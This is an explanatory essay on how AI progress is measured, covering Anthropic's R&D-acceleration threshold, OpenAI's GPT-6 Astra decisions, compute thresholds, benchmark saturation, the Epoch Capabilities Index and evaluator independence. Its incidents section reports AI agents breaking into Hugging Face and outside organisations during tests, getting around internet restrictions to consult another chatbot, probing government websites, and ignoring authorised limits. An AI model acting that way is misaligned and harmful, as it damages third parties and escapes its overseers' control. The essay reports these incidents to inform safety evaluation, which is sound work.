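Anthropic measures the pace of progress with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The policy distinguishes productivity from progress, and these figures show that a staff survey could produce a very different result from the index.

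Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Saturated tests could hide some of the acceleration, and more training on test-like tasks could exaggerate it.

Anthropic estimated 1.88 for Mythos 5.2, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. It refitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher. On 9 November, it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Thezvi thought the figures could not support that decision. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already argued from METR's report that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

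They disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof. For a developer that must rule out a doubling before it continues, 32 results out of 100 are far too many, though an estimate of 1.88 is too low to show that a doubling has already happened. Rule-out reasoning puts the burden on the developer. By that standard the critics are right, and Anthropic's conclusion makes sense only if the burden no longer rests with the developer.

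A day later, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that this need not contradict the system card, which covered one model, because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

Forecasts have an advantage over benchmark trends, which show a speedup only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration in time. The August report put the speedup at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, though Zinner reports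 that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that details of what was driving the speedup could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

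Meeting the threshold did not stop development. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy calls for more thorough tests of whether models behave as intended. It also calls for records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

### Tests, incidents and the decisions of 2026

The policy no longer required a pause, partly because Anthropic had rewritten it in February. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to halt development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition seems to have been the main reason for the change, since no test result or incident prompted it. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it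 can't commit to following alone.

Some of those plans don't depend on a threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to build an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme do. Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early. Such a goal is easier to check than a claim that a model lacks an ability, but meeting it may not be enough if a model is much more dangerous than expected.

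OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra came closer to the original reasoning. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability, the highest in its framework. On 1 September, according to Axios, the company confirmed that Astra had crossed that threshold and, rather than halting, limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It began releasing the model two days later. An assessment of what the model could do apparently drove the decision to restrict access, although a recent incident had probably made OpenAI more cautious.

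In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Later in September, an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI acted in response to its agents' behavior, without any evaluation score having crossed a threshold.

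The July break-in took place during an evaluation, so testing produced the evidence that led to the first pause. But that evidence was the agents' actions against an outside company, which would not have shown up in their test score.

Incidents also affected Anthropic's judgement of risk. In late July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the incidents.

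According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. These tests measured how the model behaved, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model can do. A model could fall well below every capability threshold and still ignore its instructions. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had appeared in Scale AI's rankings for Humanity's Last Exam, so OpenAI had continued with the series. The ranking doesn't show when the pause in training ended or what safeguards the company had added.

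An incident is more convincing evidence that a model is dangerous than a high score on an easy test, because nobody has to infer the danger from a stand-in task. But relying on incidents is a much worse way to find out, because other people may already have been harmed by then. A company that sees no incidents also can't tell whether its models are safe or its monitoring has missed something.

### Thresholds set by training compute

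Lawmakers can instead base thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, which doesn't require testing a model's abilities. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model is capable enough to warrant extra duties if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

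A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European limit. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the limit. The largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is above the European limit and below the Californian one, while the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is below both. Unlike an evaluation score, training compute can't be distorted by saturation, cheating or memorised answers.

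The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures only what went into training, and models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in ability, as Gopher and Chinchilla did. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss more models that are as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. It also misses improvements that need no training, such as the harness settings that raised Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

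These errors matter less if the compute limit only decides which developers must test their models. The developer of a harmless model above the limit then has to pay for an unnecessary evaluation, which is cheap compared with the training run. Missing a dangerous model below the limit is more serious. The European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models on other grounds, including benchmark results, and Akhtar and colleagues cite its Article 51 as an example of regulation that depends on benchmarks. A regulator who designates models by their benchmark results has to choose tests that the latest models have not saturated.

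## How researchers have repaired or replaced failing tests

The obvious way to repair a saturated test is to write harder questions. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve, but models saturated the hardest tier only 14 months after its launch.

Test makers also have to decide how much the questions should vary in difficulty. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that if all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models near that level very well and other models hardly at all. If the difficulty varies widely, the test is useful for more models, but only a few questions help separate any two of them, so the comparison is noisy. Test makers can avoid this trade-off only by writing more questions.

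Hard questions are expensive because experts have to write them. Lambert notes that the people who wrote the tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, averaged 14 years' experience. Experts also make mistakes that few others can catch. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. But chemists expect oganesson to be a reactive solid, and laboratories have only ever made a few atoms of it.

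Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual way of building reasoning tests no longer works. These tests consisted of text, took experts a few hours at most, were easy to mark, and contained tasks that experts did better than models. Test makers now have to give up at least one of these features, which usually takes more time and money. The cheapest option is to use pictures. For example, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right in May 2026.

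### Secret, renewed and corrected tests

Keeping questions private, or replacing them regularly, protects a test against memorised answers. But few people can check a private test for mistakes, which may help explain why FrontierMath's faulty problems went uncorrected for so long. Testing a commercial model also requires sending the questions to the developer's servers, so testers rely on the developer not to keep them. Replacing questions regularly avoids old leaks, but a model's score on this year's questions can't be compared directly with another model's score on last year's. Neither method prevents saturation, and LiveBench's top five models were nearly tied despite its fresh questions.

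Correcting a test's faulty questions may not keep it useful for long. Models saturated the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier in about three months. Formally retiring a test at least stops people from relying on a bad score, but it doesn't guarantee a better replacement, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to get more information from saturated tests without changing the questions. For each question, they entered the answers of eight closely matched models in a knockout tournament. A language model judged every match against a checklist, which became more detailed in later rounds. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with rankings from comparing every pair of answers. On HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, the tournament cost about $59, compared with $174 for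 judging every pair.

This shows that the tournament closely approximates the full comparison of all pairs, but not that its ranking is right, because a model also judged the full comparison. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the full comparison tended to rank less accurate models higher, with a correlation of −0.57 between its ranking and the ranking by accuracy. Either the small differences in accuracy were mostly noise, or the judge favoured something other than accuracy, such as clearly written working. A buyer who cares only about correct answers would have no reason to prefer the new ranking.

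### Error bars and repeated answers

Error bars help people avoid mistaking luck for a lead. Miller, who brought together the standard methods in 2024, recommended having a model answer each question several times, as well as comparing models question by question. Later work by Wang, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises, separated the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in the answers. With n questions and K answers to each, the standard error is

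√((V_q + V_a/K)/n)

V_q is the variance between questions, which arises because some are easier than others, and V_a is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Suppose a model scores 70% on 500 questions, with V_q = 0.14 and V_a = 0.07. With one answer per question, the standard error is about 2.0 points. With ten, it falls only to 1.7 points, because the 500 questions are the same. A tester who treated the 5,000 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.65 points, which is about 60% too small.

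Repeated answers help much more when comparing two models on the same test. If the same questions are hard for both, the variance between questions largely cancels out. In the best case, where it cancels completely, ten answers per question reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores from 1.7 points to 0.5. Lambert says that ten repetitions turned the programming test LiveCodeBench from one of the noisier tests into a very stable one, but also multiplied its cost by ten.

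The statistical methods are sound, but people often misapply them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, who found that typical reported standard errors were 40 to 60% too small. A lead that looks like 2.5 standard errors may therefore be only 1 to 1.5. Even a correct error bar can't show whether a question has leaked or the test measures the wrong skill.

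### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Old tests are too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones, so models from different periods may have no useful test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares them by combining many tests. It adapts item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which are related by

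expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as models improve. Two benchmarks in the table have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates these models better but stops being useful sooner. A model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

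The index uses models that took both an old test and a new one to link models that never took the same test. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the old test has a difficulty of 120.

| | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | Not tested | 116 |
| Model B | 85% | 10% | 137 |
| Model C | Not tested | 60% | 163 |

B's score of 85% on the old test puts its capability at 137. Since B scored only 10% on the new test, that test must have a difficulty of about 159. C scored slightly above 50% on the new test, so its capability is about 163, or 47 points above A's. The estimate of C's capability depends heavily on B's scores. If B had scored 15% on the new test instead of 10%, the estimate would have been almost five points lower.

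With many linking models, such errors partly cancel out. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the observed scores. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a range of plausible values for every other model. It uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about how capability depends on time or training compute.

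Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so the index agrees fairly well with a measure based on the length of real tasks. However, the index now includes METR's results, so it is no longer an independent check on them.

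Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether such an index could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. It usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, so they recommend using it to decide when to investigate further. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling in its own version of the index. Anthropic calculates its version differently, so the 38% figure doesn't apply directly, but it is a good reason to look for other evidence.

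### What a single number leaves out

A combined index still needs some tests that the best models haven't saturated. With a slope of 0.1, scores of 98% and 99% imply capabilities seven points apart, so one more correct answer in a hundred could look like months of progress. Epoch AI partly guards against this by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues also suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models had yet done well on them.

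Some faults in the scores also affect the index. Epoch AI adjusts for known error rates and guessing, and it reduces the effect of selective reporting by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. But Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* says that when a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, the index uses the highest. This shows what the model can do at its best, but favours models that people have tested more often. The index will also overestimate a model if its developer trains specifically for several of the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

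A single overall score also hides specialisation. On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A software company that followed the overall index would have chosen the weaker model for its work. The problem is worse when the comparison includes people. The forum post *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles but little better than guessing on hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. It proposes scoring four skills separately.

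The overall order can also depend on which other models take part. In the earlier worked example, two weak newcomers reversed the order of two leaders in a ranking by average place. Zhang and Hardt showed that this is a general problem for benchmarks that combine many tasks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt explains that more varied tasks necessarily make a ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes. If every task ranks the models in the same order, newcomers can't alter it. When the tasks produce different orders, the benchmark needs a rule for weighing them, and newcomers can change the result of applying that rule.

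ECI is less exposed to this because it uses the size of each score instead of the model's rank. Still, Epoch AI re-estimates everything when new results arrive, and warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if its own scores haven't changed. For example, a weak new model's results could make the estimated slope of a coding test steeper, which would change how much that test affects the leading models. The choice of tests matters too. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Anyone who wanted to rely on Astra's two-point lead would need to check that it survived small changes to the list of models and tests.

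A developer could also exploit the rule deliberately. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats tasks as voters and models as candidates, and assumes that training for a task takes the same effort however many places the model gains. If so, a developer who wants to rise in a ranking based on places should aim to come first on a few tasks rather than improve a little on many. A model that comes fifth on each of ten tasks has an average place of 5. Training it to win three of them improves the average to 3.8, even with no progress on the other seven.

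### FrontierMath Erdős

An unsolved problem has no known answer for a model to have memorised or a test maker to have got wrong. In September 2026, Epoch AI launched a test made up of such problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) wanted to address the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their models' successes on open problems but not their failures. Without knowing how many problems a model has tried, nobody can calculate its success rate.

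Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a program checks the proof. The model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can't use the internet, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

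At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in further attempts Astra solved one of its two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, so its success was probably not luck. The other models had only one try each and might have solved something with more. The test could not rank those four models, just as a saturated test can't rank the best ones.

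With a larger budget per attempt, Astra solved three more problems, each at a cost of more than $300. The need for formal proofs may also have held the models back. When an OpenAI model resolved an earlier Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A low score can therefore mean that a model found the right idea but couldn't formalise it within the budget.

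The supply of unsolved problems shrank quickly. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model to try about 4,000 problems and has since withdrawn three of the manuscripts. By 29 October, after about two months, people or models had solved a quarter of the test's conjectures (17 of 68), many of them through OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

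Models trained after those proofs appeared may have learned them. Epoch AI can deal with this by comparing all models on the problems that were still open when the newest model's training data ended. But the 51 that remained in late October are probably harder on average than the original set, since easier problems tend to be solved first. Weaker models may all score zero on them, and the test shrinks with each new solution.

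### Asking people to judge real work

Researchers study real work to check whether a test measures what a customer needs. In a METR study, maintainers rejected about half of the code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Another METR study found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down.

Tests that rely on human judges are difficult to reuse because people have to judge each new model's answers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tests models on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept unpublished. In its second round, four AI systems tried ten problems, and at least one succeeded on seven of them. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions. Each submission needed two or three reviews, for a total of between 78 and 117. The referees could judge novelty and clarity as well as correctness, which a program can't do reliably, but their verdicts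 were more subjective than a program's.

Epoch AI suggests entering models in competitions where experts already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Journals and writing contests could also judge AI submissions. This would reduce the cost of finding judges, but developers wouldn't control when the judging happens. A team that has to choose between two training mixtures this week can't wait for a journal to review its model's papers.

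### Who can afford to test

Testing has become expensive now that models work through long tasks with tools. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than two dollars each. By early 2026 the leaderboard had grown, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the total at about $46,000 for 242 evaluations, an average of $190 to test one system on one whole benchmark.

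Harder tests cost far more to run. Astra's single pass through FrontierMath Erdős cost about $20,000, and all of Epoch AI's attempts with it cost more than $220,000 in total. Lambert cites an estimate of over $100,000 for a thorough run of a modern set of agent tests. Repeating every task ten times to reduce noise would raise the cost of the 242 evaluations to $460,000.

A leading developer can easily pay this, but many university groups and small companies can't. They can still afford multiple-choice tests, but most of those no longer distinguish between the best models. For harder tests, they have to use fewer tasks, test fewer models or accept the developers' own scores. Halving the number of tasks halves the bill but increases the standard error by about 40%. That may be acceptable for finding large differences, but not for checking a developer's claimed two-point lead.

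Kapoor and Stroebl found that higher reasoning effort, which costs more per attempt, reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. An outsider with little money might therefore learn more from testing several models at moderate effort than from testing one at the highest.

### Independence

Outside evaluators often get their funding from the companies whose models they test. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions, according to an Epoch AI statement reproduced by Lightnews. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI had access to 28 of the hardest tier's 48 private problems, along with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself.

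Epoch AI could use the withheld problems to check whether OpenAI's models did suspiciously better on the ones the company had seen. But with so few problems, the check could reliably detect only a large advantage. If a model solved about half of each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 points, so OpenAI's access would have to raise the score by about 29 points before the difference became statistically significant. A smaller advantage could still have put OpenAI's model ahead of a rival's.

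Google DeepMind paid for the study behind ECI, and some of its researchers helped write it. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index itself is an independent product to which Epoch has full rights. Neither arrangement shows that the results are biased, and without such funding these tests might not exist. But DARPA's contestants in the 1980s did not pay for the tests or see any of the answers. Funding from several rival developers, or from a government, would reduce the risk of a single company influencing a test.

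Outside evaluators also depend on developers to show them unreleased models and internal results. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could see how many versions a developer had tested and which scores it had left out. This access would address selective reporting better than a new benchmark would.

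When METR examined Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the key evidence, so the public has to trust METR as well as Anthropic. Embedded evaluators would be more convincing if they could publish unfavourable conclusions without the developer's approval and without risking their access.

### Does each repair restart the cycle?

A sceptic could argue that repairing and replacing tests only delays the next failure. FrontierMath replaced tests that had become too easy, and its hardest tier soon needed replacing too. Even the unsolved problems that Epoch AI collected soon began to run out. Lambert calls benchmarks consumable and says that every era of testing ends in saturation.

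The objection applies to fixed sets of questions, but some repairs outlast the test they were made for. A method for calculating error bars also works on the next benchmark. ECI keeps old results useful after a test has saturated, and giving models the same practice before testing them can make results more consistent across many different benchmarks. Epoch AI also recommends tasks with no maximum score, such as making a program run as fast as possible. Developers can still train for these tasks, but there is always room for a better model to improve on the record.

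Whether the cycle matters also depends on how long a decision takes. A research team choosing its training data needs a test to stay informative for only a few weeks, so FrontierMath lasted more than long enough. A regulator who writes a benchmark into a rule may need it to stay informative for years. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the current index. At that rate, the leading model would go from 20% to 80% in about a year on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, and in a little over two years on one like WeirdML.

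A regulator might therefore prefer the test that lasts longer, while a developer comparing two similar models would learn more from the steeper one. Both need to start on a replacement early, because on a test like ARC-AGI the leading model would take only about half a year to go from 50% to 80%. That leaves little time to find experts, write new questions and check the answers.
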